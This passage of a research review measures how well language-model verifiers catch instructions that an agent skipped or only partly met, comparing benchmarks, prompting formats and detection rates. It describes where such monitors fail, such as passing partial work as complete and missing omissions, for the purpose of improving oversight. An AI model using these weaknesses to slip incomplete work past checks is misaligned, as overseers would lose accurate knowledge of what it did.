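| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes, the domain closest to a coding agent's work. Thinking raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but it used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the task contained.

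Models were much better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about as often as they had deleted them, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they look out of place in a code change even to a reader who hasn't seen the original. Lines in the same style as the document would have made the comparison fairer and might have narrowed the gap.

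Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to find the one instruction in thirty that an agent skipped. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, because a couple of false alarms lower F1 more when few lines are missing.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on other parts of a text. Attention matches a query against "keys" that belong to the words in the text. A deleted line has no words in the shortened version, so the query has no key to match at the gap. Scores rose when the markers put words there, which supports this explanation.

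The evidence that attention handles gaps poorly is fairly weak. A marker at each gap also shows any reader where to look and how many lines are missing, so it would probably raise scores even if attention handled gaps well. The deleted line is also still in the original, where the model can attend to it and then search for it in the copy. Attention to gaps can't be the whole problem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on code changes even when every gap was marked.

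AbsenceBench tests exact deletions, which a simple program could find by comparing the two versions line by line. But a verifier checking an agent's work has to compare meanings, since "update the changelog" shares hardly any words with the edit that would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues expect more natural cases to be harder, and they warn that a model that solves AbsenceBench might still handle other omissions badly.

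The 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing evaluations so that others can repeat them, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench on 3,278 examples, but the model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, is also from 2025. The evidence from newer models comes from other tasks.

### Reviewing a drafted answer key

Chen and colleagues tested the argument about answer keys by planting mistakes in word lists. They took 240 word definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms, and gave models a list of words for each definition. One version of each list was correct, another had two wrong words added, and a third had two correct words removed. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

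| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Removed words restored | Unsupported additions per correct list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught most of the wrong words but restored few of the missing ones. They added about one word per list even when the list was already correct, so they weren't simply reluctant to add words. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also proposed 5.46 unsupported words per correct list. Some of those may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so that figure probably overstates its errors.

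Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on lists that had exact answers, to rule out disputes over synonyms. The reviewer received 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so it could find an omission by checking each word against the rule. It caught 94.3% of the wrong entries and restored 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals on 64.0% of the correct answer keys and additions on 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30.3 percentage points for wrong entries and 9.2 for omissions, and the 95% confidence interval for omissions includes zero.

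The subtraction is crude, because adding any word to a correct key is easier than naming the exact word that someone removed. But it reflects a real problem for the user. If a reviewer suggests additions to more than half of the complete keys, its report of a missing entry is only weak evidence that the key is incomplete.

The same paper describes a school assessment system in which models wrote answer keys and then reviewed them. An automated grader attributed 316 failures to omissions from the keys and 33 to wrong entries. During the review rounds, wrong entries became rarer while omissions became more common. This fits the argument, but the grader was unreliable, repeating only 25% of its "fail" verdicts when it judged the same fill-in items again.

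### A list of what is missing, or a question about each requirement

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* takes its title from another experiment, which bears more directly on how to prompt a verifier. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a simple rule. The models listed all the words that satisfied the rule in one version and judged each word separately in the other. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.48 when listing and 0.77 when judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 and 0.93. Each model had the same words and rule in both versions, so missing information did not cause the gap.

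These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, even at a low setting, it scored 0.98 on both versions. Claude Opus 4.8 also nearly closed its gap, scoring 0.96 for listing and 1.00 for judging. Reasoning presumably lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list.

Reasoning helped less when the models had no short rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also had models write program tests from a description. They compared how well those tests separated correct programs from faulty ones with how well the same models judged the programs directly. With reasoning, the gap between the two fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

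None of these experiments asked a model which instructions an agent had skipped, so applying their results to verifiers is an inference. Asking a verifier to "list what is missing" resembles the listing task, while asking about each requirement separately resembles the judging task. A verifier that answers without reasoning will therefore probably overlook more when asked for a list. Separate questions also work rather like the markers in AbsenceBench. For example, the agent's record may contain nothing about the changelog, but "Did the agent add a changelog entry for this change?" gives the verifier something to look for.

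The difference may be smaller with a reasoning model, because it can go through the instructions one by one before it answers an open request. But a user who sees only the final list can't tell whether it did. Instructions to an agent are also usually less precise than "contains a double letter", so results on program tests may be a better guide than results on word lists.

Medical notes provide a closer test. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare the transcript of a consultation with a note that a model drafted from it. The researchers, who build such judges commercially, removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, with guessing expected to score 0.5. Eight simple judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or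 altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Those eight designs answered without reasoning. Two of them, rerun with a Gemini model that always reasons, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. So reasoning did not remove the difference in ordinary prose.

In practice, a judge never has the correct version to compare with. In the main tests, the most sensitive yes-or-no design flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

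The best of the eight designs scored 0.69 when the removed fact was completely gone from the note and 0.53, its lowest score, when the note still stated the fact in full somewhere else. An agent's half-finished work may cause a similar problem. In the billing example, the agent ran the tests only once, but that could make it look as if it had met the requirement to run them before and after.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. This result supports the inference about separate questions, but the method still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions.

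Another judge that listed facts first did better on omissions than on added or altered facts, the reverse of the usual pattern. This makes sense because a check that starts from the transcript has no step that would reveal an invented statement in the note. So whether a missing item is harder to find depends partly on which text the check starts from. Similarly, a verifier that only works through a checklist could miss actions that nobody asked the agent to take.

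People may not share the models' weakness at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Models also don't always find unmet instructions harder to recognize than met ones. On the SEQUOR benchmark, violations were easier for them to recognize than compliance.

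### Content that is present but inadequate

Looking only for omissions can also give a falsely reassuring result. In *Beyond Omission*, Roy (2026) had three models answer 157 requests for help in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Each request had a fixed list of requirements. Some were critical, meaning that leaving one out could create a serious risk or defeat the purpose of the answer. A judge model marked each requirement and gave a reason whenever the answer fell short.

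The models almost never left out a critical requirement entirely. The omission rate was 0% to 3% for every model in every language version, with no detectable difference between English and Bengali. But the share of answers that met every requirement and contained no unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points lower in Bengali. The whole difference came from the two smaller models, which more often gave a wrong value, a step without its check, or a precaution without the condition it depended on.

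One request was for the safest immediate response when a user's files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. A good answer is to disconnect the computer from the network and leave the affected files alone. In Bengali, Qwen3.5-9B never mentioned disconnecting, which counts as an omission. It discussed the files but advised removing any virus and restoring the system to an earlier date, which could destroy the evidence. A count of omissions would include only the first mistake.

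Across all the answers, 339 judgments on critical requirements fell below full marks, and only 38 of them, about one in nine, were omissions. The judge might have overlooked some omissions, but a native speaker who checked 81 critical requirements without seeing the judge's marks agreed with it in 79 cases about whether the answer had omitted the requirement. The requests averaged fewer than five requirements each, so an agent with dozens of instructions may well omit a larger share.

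The same distinction matters when someone asks a verifier which instructions the agent did not "address". The billing agent ran the tests, so the verifier could reasonably mark requirement 4 as addressed, even though the first run is missing. It is safer to ask whether the agent fully carried out each instruction.

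## How often does a verifier catch unmet requirements in a single response?

The best model tested against the largest set of human labels probably catches about 60% of unmet requirements, and weaker models catch far fewer. These figures come from studies of single responses, which are short enough for people to read in full and label as meeting or failing each requirement on a checklist. Researchers then give a verifier the same response and checklist and compare its verdicts with the human labels.

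For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, respond to 141 instructions from two older benchmarks. They chose a small model because stronger ones tend to meet nearly every requirement, which leaves a verifier few failures to find. People then judged 555 of the 653 requirements to be met, 33 partly met and 65 unmet. Three annotators labeled a tenth of the instructions independently, and each pair agreed well, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.93.

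Each verifier received the full checklist in one prompt, with instructions to be strict, judge each requirement independently and not assume missing information. It had to choose "yes", "partial" or "no" for every requirement. The table shows the results for some of the models. The last column is the share of requirements on which a model changed its verdict at least once in five identical runs.

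| Verifier | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdict changed in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
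| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |
| Always answers "met" (calculated) | None | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |

### The base-rate trap

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 0.858, only about five more correct verdicts than a program would get by answering "met" every time (555/653, or 0.850). Of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Lee and colleagues tested, eight scored below what that program would.

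Macro-F1 exposes the useless program. Its precision for "met" is 0.850 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that label is

2 × 0.850 × 1 / (0.850 + 1) = 0.919

A baseline that always gives the same one of the three labels has an F1 of 0 for the other two, so its average F1 is about 0.31. Every real model scored higher, so they all found some of the problems.

A verifier can also have low accuracy because it flags too much. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got about 147 verdicts wrong. Only 98 requirements were partly met or unmet, so at least 49 of those errors were false alarms on requirements that the response had met. Its accuracy was well below Qwen3.5-4B's, but its macro-F1 was higher. A user looking for skipped instructions might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2, since a false alarm takes only a moment to check, while a miss can go unnoticed.

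The more requirements an agent meets, the more accuracy overstates how well a verifier catches the unmet ones. On the benchmark's easiest instructions, the responses met 120 of 131 requirements, so a program that always answers "met" would be 92% accurate. On the most complex instructions, it would be 76% accurate. A verifier's accuracy therefore means little without the share of requirements that were met.

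### Partial work passed as complete

The models did well on met requirements, less well on unmet ones, and worst by far on partly met ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three categories), at 0.637. If its F1 for "met" was around 0.9, the other two averaged about 0.5.

When a requirement was partly met, most of the models labeled it "met" more often than "partly met", so they would probably pass requirement 4 in the billing example.

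The three-label scoring is stricter than a user needs because it counts marking a partly met requirement "unmet" as an error, even though the user still learns that something is wrong. Only 33 requirements were partly met, so each one changes a model's recall for that label by three percentage points.

A middle label can also lead a verifier to understate outright failures. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a user's constraints while developing ideas over several turns, let its judge choose between "satisfied", "stretched" and "violated". Of the 470 constraints that the judge did not pass, it called 450 stretched and only 20 violated. Human raters, who labeled a smaller sample, did not pass 106 constraints and called 59 of them violated. Among the 486 constraints that both labeled, the judge chose "satisfied" for 21 that the raters called violated.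 That is at least about 36% of the shared constraints that the raters called violated, since there were at most 59 of those.

### Different verdicts on the same response

A verifier can give a different answer when it is run again. Lee and colleagues ran each model five times on identical input at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave differing verdicts across the five runs on 14.7% of requirements, which would be four or five requirements on a checklist of 30.

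Some of these changes would not matter to a user, because the count includes switches between "partly met" and "unmet", both of which indicate a problem. Comparing five runs also gives a higher figure than comparing two. On average, two runs of GPT-5.2 with reasoning disagreed on 7.4% of requirements.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made three of them less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 2.9% of requirements without reasoning and 14.1% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly more stable. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how models settle borderline cases, which could improve some verdicts and make others vary more.

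Even with randomness turned off, some verdicts changed when the prompt was edited in ways that should not matter. Reordering the checklist, reformatting it, or moving sections of the prompt changed between 2.9% of verdicts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 10.5% (Llama 3.2 3B). Lightly rewording or reordering the response itself changed 3.6% to 7.5%. The edits usually corrected errors about as often as they introduced them, so they mostly added noise rather than pushing the verdicts in one direction.

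For most models, verdicts varied most across repeated runs when an instruction had only two requirements. Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest that two broad requirements leave more room for interpretation than a longer list, which spells out the task in more detail.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong. The program that always answers "met" gives the same verdict every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable of the models but had only a middling macro-F1. Repeating a check can reveal which verdicts are unstable, but not an omission that the verifier misses every time.

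### A larger test with a human baseline

MCJudgeBench has only 98 requirements that were not fully met. IF-RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues, is much larger. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 requirements each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models, which gives roughly 32,000 verdicts to compare. The labels are "followed" or "not followed", and 74.6% are "followed". Where the source benchmark had scripts, they supplied the labels. Otherwise, two people judged each response, and an inspector settled disagreements and spot-checked the rest.

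Wen and colleagues also tested human annotators as verifiers, using people who had not worked on the original labels. They report separate F1 scores for met and unmet requirements, but no detection rates. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from those F1 scores and the 74.6% figure.

| Verifier | F1, met | F1, unmet | Estimated detection rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
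| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 11% | 13% |

A detection rate of about 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 5% would produce Gemini-3-Pro's two F1 scores. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 requirements in the benchmark's proportions, with 746 met and 254 unmet, and flags 151 of the unmet ones and 39 of the met ones. Its precision for "unmet" is 151/190 and its recall is 151/254, which gives an F1 of 0.68. For "met", its precision is 707/810 and its recall is 707/746, which gives an F1 of 0.91.

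These estimates could be off by several points because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each instruction and then averaged the scores, while the example pools all the instructions. But they are accurate enough to show that, apart from the smallest model, the verifiers raise false alarms at about the same rate as people do and differ mainly in how many unmet requirements they miss.

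Because 74.6% of requirements were met, a program that always answered "met" would have an F1 of about 0.85 for that label, the same as Qwen-3-32B. The F1 for "unmet" is therefore much more informative.

People also miss failures. They probably caught about two-thirds of those in the final labels, which had been through discussion and another round of checking. Some requirements are open to interpretation, and the first two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.67 before their differences were resolved, so a model that disagrees with a label is not always wrong.

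Models were better at verifying requirements about numbers and format, where the standard is explicit, than requirements about style or staying in a given role or situation. They also had more trouble with instructions that set several tasks in sequence or depend on a condition, as requirement 5 does in the billing example.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether verifiers could rank several responses to the same instruction. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when the verifier's order fully matches the human one. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.609 and people scored 0.755. Rankings got worse as the number of requirements grew and when stronger models had written the responses. Verifiers may therefore be less reliable for checking a capable agent with a long instruction set, although ranking responses is a different task from finding unmet requirements in one response.

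Turning on the verifier's thinking mode and taking a majority vote both improved the rankings. GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 with thinking on and 0.284 with it off. A vote over five runs raised its score to 0.484, and using more than seven runs brought no further gain. Voting raised Qwen-3-32B's score only slightly, from 0.285 to 0.296. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it won't catch an omission that the model misses in most runs.

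### What 82% agreement can hide

Purpura and colleagues considered their judge highly reliable because it agreed with two human experts 82% and 83% of the time. We can't tell from those figures alone how many failures it caught.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored one requirement at a time from 0 to 10. Scores of 5 and above counted as a pass, although the prompt described 5 as "neutral". Averaged across the tested models, the pass rate was about 95% over the nine requirements that the judge scored, and above 98% for seven of them. It was lower for supporting every claim (83%) and avoiding superlatives without a source (72%).

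If the judge passed the same share of the 250 responses in the human check, it would have flagged about 13 of them. It agreed with the first expert on 82% of the responses, so they disagreed on 45. Even if all 13 flags were false alarms, the other 32 disagreements would be responses that the judge passed and the expert failed. In the best case for the judge, all 13 flags were right and all 45 disagreements were misses, so it would have caught 13 of 58 failures, or 22%.

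This calculation assumes that failures are as common in the 250 responses as in the full set. That may be wrong, because Purpura and colleagues chose the responses to cover every kind of requirement that the judge assesses, so the sample could contain a larger share of failures. The judge's real detection rate may be much higher than calculated. But 82% agreement is compatible with a very low detection rate, because most of the agreement could come from requirements that were plainly met.

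Publishing the full counts removes this uncertainty. For example, *LIFT* (2026) reports how many errors of each kind its judges made on 305 human-labeled cases, including 78 where the requirement was unmet.

### Why did SEQUOR find the opposite?

In all of these studies, verifiers seem prone to letting failures through. But in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers caught almost every violation and were more likely to reject good answers.

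One benchmark tested four models on 500 pairs of a task and a constraint before using models as judges. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote two answers for every pair, one told to satisfy the constraint and one told to violate it. The verifiers recognized 98.1% to 98.8% of the violating answers but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the satisfying ones. GPT-oss-120B, which the benchmark later used, recognized 98.8% and 88.3%, respectively.

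Part of the contrast arises because half of the answers in SEQUOR were violations, and F1 for "unmet" is higher when failures are common. But this can't explain most of the difference. If GPT-oss-120B kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on IF-RewardBench, its F1 for unmet requirements would be about 0.85, above both Gemini-3-Pro's 0.68 and the human score of 0.74.

Better models don't convincingly explain the difference either. In SEQUOR, GLM-4.7 recognized 98.6% of violations, while its predecessor, GLM-4.6, probably caught fewer than half of the unmet requirements in IF-RewardBench. One new version is unlikely to account for so large a difference, and Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model in IF-RewardBench, also missed many failures there.

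How Canaverde and colleagues produced the violations probably matters more. A model told to break a rule tends to break it openly. If the rule is to write in capital letters, its answer will probably contain hardly any. The responses in MCJudgeBench and IF-RewardBench came from models that were trying to comply, which means many of the failures will be near misses. SEQUOR also has no partly met answers, which were the hardest for the verifiers in MCJudgeBench to judge.

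Research on medical notes offers some support for this explanation. When Fox and colleagues added or altered a fact in a note, a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one in 94% of cases, compared with 83% when the error came from a set curated by physicians. The errors they constructed were easier to catch, but the gap was much smaller than the one between SEQUOR and IF-RewardBench.

Canaverde and colleagues also used models to filter their constraints, keeping a constraint only if three judge models agreed on whether responses followed it in at least 70% of the contexts tried. They did this to remove subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response". But the same three models were among the four verifiers in the later test, so the test left out many of the constraints they would have found hardest.

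Another filter may have biased the results toward strictness. To remove constraints that models follow anyway, Canaverde and colleagues sampled responses written without each constraint and kept the constraint only if every judge failed at least 70% of those responses. A constraint on which judges are too quick to fail responses would easily pass this filter. In the later test, it would raise the judges' scores on violations and lower their scores on compliant answers, which is the pattern SEQUOR found.

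Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct rejections. Canaverde and colleagues labeled an answer "satisfying" if they had told a model to satisfy the constraint, and they checked only a subset by hand. Models sometimes fail to follow such instructions, and a verifier that correctly rejected one of these answers would be marked wrong. The "violating" labels are likely to be more reliable, because breaking a rule on purpose is generally easier than following it.

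The verifiers in SEQUOR also judged a single constraint per answer, while those in MCJudgeBench and IF-RewardBench judged a whole checklist in one call. Judging a single constraint could have been easier, but Canaverde and colleagues didn't test both methods, so their results don't show how much difference this made.

The most plausible explanation is a combination of deliberate violations and filtered constraints. If that is right, a user can expect a verifier to catch close to 98% of blatant breaches of rules about form, but a much smaller share of the failures of an agent that tried to comply.

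### Omissions have no figure of their own

These studies provide even less evidence about omissions, because their labels rarely separate them from other failures. Lee and colleagues define "no" as "clearly violated or missing". Wen and colleagues use the same label for anything not followed. Canaverde and colleagues left out constraints on content (the topics or details a response should cover), so their verifiers were not tested on skipped topics.

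The number of "no" labels can also exceed the number of things a response left out. One instruction in MCJudgeBench asked for a verdict on whether a video game was R-rated, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response was just "R-rated". The annotators marked three requirements "no": the explanation, its length and its tone. The model had left out only the explanation, and a verifier that noticed this would probably get all three labels right.

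Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes, described earlier, is an exception because it gives separate figures for omissions. However, each flawed note contained exactly one planted error, while real notes often contain several. The researchers also checked the "complete" notes against a list of facts, not the full transcript. Some of these notes may therefore have had real omissions, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower than reported.

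The figures also changed on real notes from commercial suppliers, where detection and false alarms both rose steeply under the same rules for raising a flag. After Fox and colleagues adjusted those rules, a prompt they had refined still caught more omissions than a simple judge, with half as many false alarms. The original detection rates, which did not hold on real notes, are even less likely to hold for an agent's instructions.

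Someone could sort MCJudgeBench's 65 unmet requirements into omissions and violations. This would take little work and be worth doing, but the sample is small. If 30 of them were omissions and a verifier caught half, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 32% to 68%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take nearly 400 omissions.

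## How much does the way of asking change the verdict?

The detection rates so far depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a different prompt can change them considerably. On one set of requirements, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63% or 82%, depending on how the researchers asked. A user can choose how many requirements go into one call, whether the model gives reasons before its verdict, how much of the agent's work it sees, and what scale it answers on. With enough labeled examples, a user can also train a model for the job.

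### One requirement per call or the whole checklist

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared batching, which means asking about several requirements in one call, with asking about one requirement at a time. They took 20,685 requirements that people had written or checked for six existing benchmarks, and had nine open models respond to the instructions, so the failures are real. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B for verdicts in four ways. The table shows balanced accuracy on a sample of the finished benchmark and on its Hard cases alone.

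| Way of asking | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, Hard | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole checklist, verdict only | 63.4% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 49.0% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 70.4% | 59.0% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| One at a time, verdict only | 75.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| One at a time, reasons first | 82.2% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 62.8% |

When both models gave reasons, asking about each requirement separately raised GPT-4.1's score by 12 points and Qwen's by 7 or 8. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to overlook requirements when it judges many at once.

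The 12-point gap is probably too large because of how Pan and colleagues chose their cases. They first had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2) judge every response against its whole checklist, and threw out each requirement on which all four agreed. The same four then judged the remaining requirements one at a time, giving reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the case went into the Easy part of the benchmark (2,034 cases). If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four explanations and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the case went into the Hard part (1,452 cases). Otherwise, Pan and colleagues dropped it.

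This procedure favors separate questions. In every Easy case, at least one of the four models contradicted the final label when it saw the whole checklist, and all four matched it when they saw the requirement alone. GPT-4.1 was one of those four, so its score of 95.7% on Easy cases, with separate questions and reasons, mostly measures whether it repeats its earlier answers. The Hard cases allow a fairer comparison, because the models disagreed under both formats and other models supplied the labels. On those cases, separate questions with reasons beat the whole checklist by only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen.

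The advantage of checking requirements one at a time also varies with the kind of instruction. In conversations of several turns, GPT-4.1 with reasons scored 83.5% when checking requirements one at a time and 57.9% when checking whole checklists. For instructions in a system prompt, which resemble an agent's standing rules, it scored 81.5% and 79.7%. On the Hard system-prompt cases, both models did better with the whole checklist. Long lists can't be the main cause of the gap, since most of the system-prompt cases come from the source with the longest checklists, about ten requirements each.

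Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, give a better idea of what batching does in ordinary cases, because they did not select for disagreement and people supplied most of their 5,335 labels. GPT-4.1 lost only 2.3 points of average F1 when it judged whole checklists at once. Three models that reason before answering (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) gained 1 to 2 points, and Gemini-3-Pro scored about the same either way. These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, whose two models don't reason unless prompted to.

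Average F1 doesn't show which errors changed, so the next table gives estimated detection and false-alarm rates, calculated by the method used earlier for IF-RewardBench. It covers CFBench, a Chinese benchmark that supplied 1,070 of the requirements, 252 of which were unmet. The estimates assume that Wen and colleagues calculated F1 over all the requirements together.

| Verifier | Way of asking | F1, met | F1, unmet | Estimated detection rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
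| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | One at a time | 0.919 | 0.689 | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole checklist | 0.918 | 0.637 | 50% | 2% |
| o4-mini | One at a time | 0.927 | 0.755 | 74% | 7% |
| o4-mini | Whole checklist | 0.935 | 0.761 | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | One at a time | 0.934 | 0.794 | 82% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Whole checklist | 0.945 | 0.808 | 76% | 4% |

All three models probably caught more unmet requirements when asked about each one separately, and they raised more false alarms. The two reasoning models score higher on whole checklists because the drop in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. Separate questions may still be better for finding skipped instructions. But in TRACE, another of the four collections, o4-mini caught more with the whole checklist, by the same calculation.

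Gemini-3-Pro's estimated detection rate is also well above the 60% from IF-RewardBench. On TRACE, its rate falls to 59% with the whole checklist, so the choice of instructions and responses can matter more than the format.

Separate calls are expensive because each one repeats the instructions and the response. If these total 5,000 tokens, checking 30 requirements one at a time uses about 150,000 input tokens, while checking them all in a single call uses little more than 5,000. Most users can afford separate calls for a short response. For a long one, it makes sense to reserve them for the requirements where a miss would do the most damage.

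### How hard are the hard cases?

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, reached a balanced accuracy of just 56.0% on Pan and colleagues' Hard cases, where guessing would give 50%. This score doesn't represent its usual accuracy, since the Hard cases make up only about 7% of the requirements collected and were selected because four capable models couldn't agree on them. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the Easy cases, which also exclude every requirement that was uncontroversial among the four models from the start.

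The labels are imperfect too. Two people judged a sample of 160 cases, resolved their disagreements, and agreed with the benchmark's labels 85% of the time. A verifier that always gave the human answer would score only about 85%. o3 scored highest on the Hard cases, at 84.8%, but it helped write those labels, so its score is not independent. Among models that had no part in the labeling, Gemini-3-Pro scored highest at 83.0%, which is about as high a score as can be reliably measured with these labels. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3%.

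Pan and colleagues also sorted the requirements by type. In one type, the response must complete a specified task or produce a required item, so it is the closest to an instruction that an agent might skip. GPT-4o judged 66.3% of these correctly, against 71.2% of all requirements. For o3-mini, the figures were 72.4% and 81.4%, and Qwen3-235B showed a smaller drop. Only gpt-oss-120b did as well on this type as on the rest. The type covers half-done work as well as omissions, so these figures are not detection rates for omissions.

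### Reasons before the verdict

Asking for reasons before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points for both models, whether the questions were asked separately or as a whole checklist. The way Pan and colleagues selected their cases can't explain all of this gain, because Qwen2.5-32B improved too and took no part in the labeling. Its largest gain was on the Hard cases judged one at a time, where it rose from 51.0%, close to guessing, to 62.8%.

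Pan and colleagues think that writing out reasons makes a model base its verdict on evidence. It also makes the answer for every requirement longer. MCJudgeBench showed that a model's built-in reasoning can make its verdicts vary more from run to run.

Asking verifiers about each requirement separately, and asking for reasons, also brought their pass rates closer together. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 judge the same responses from a small model. When asked for only verdicts on whole checklists, GPT-4o passed 80% of the requirements and GPT-5.1 passed 55%. With separate questions and reasons, the three pass rates were between 62% and 74%. The models may have converged on the right answers or on the same wrong ones. A user who switched verifiers could still see the score change by up to 12 points.

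### Showing only the relevant passage

Scoping, which means showing the verifier only the part of the work a requirement applies to, produced the largest improvement of any choice in the judge study in *LIFT*, a benchmark in which models draft a document to a given outline. Most of its requirements apply to a single section each, such as a requirement that the section on a tournament's history describe its origins. The study used 305 human-labeled cases. The requirement was met in 227 of them and unmet in 78.

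Each verifier judged one requirement per call. In the unscoped version, it received the complete document and the original request with all its requirements. In the scoped version, it received a short request for only the relevant section, along with that section's text or just the table, list or code in question.

| Verifier | What it saw | Unmet requirements caught (of 78) | False alarms (of 227) | Macro-F1 |
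| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant passage | 28 | 39 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant passage | 48 | 72 | 0.619 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |

When given the whole document, Gemma-4-31B passed almost everything. Scoping raised its detection rate from 13% to 42% and added only three false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate rose more, from 5% to 63%, but it also flagged 42% of the met requirements, so two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Much of the change came from flagging more requirements overall, whether or not they were met. Its balanced accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, while Gemma's rose from 56% to 70%.

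The researchers conclude that a verifier with a long document mostly fails to find the right passage, but judges the passage reasonably well once it has it. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the scoped prompt also left out the other requirements in the request, and the shorter request may explain some of the gain.

The annotators saw the same passage as the scoped verifier. If a document covered a required point in the wrong section, they would mark the requirement unmet, but a verifier reading the whole document might find the point and mark the requirement met. This could explain some of the 68 requirements that Gemma missed in the unscoped version.

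The sample also makes Qwen2.5-32B look more likely to flag cases than it is. The researchers drew cases according to that model's scoped verdicts, and it had flagged nearly half of the final sample. If it flags a smaller share of ordinary cases, both its false-alarm rate and its detection rate would be lower in normal use.

The exact choice of excerpt seems to matter little. Showing the whole section instead of just the table or list inside it changed macro-F1 by at most one point, and adding the scoring guide to the prompt had an equally small effect.

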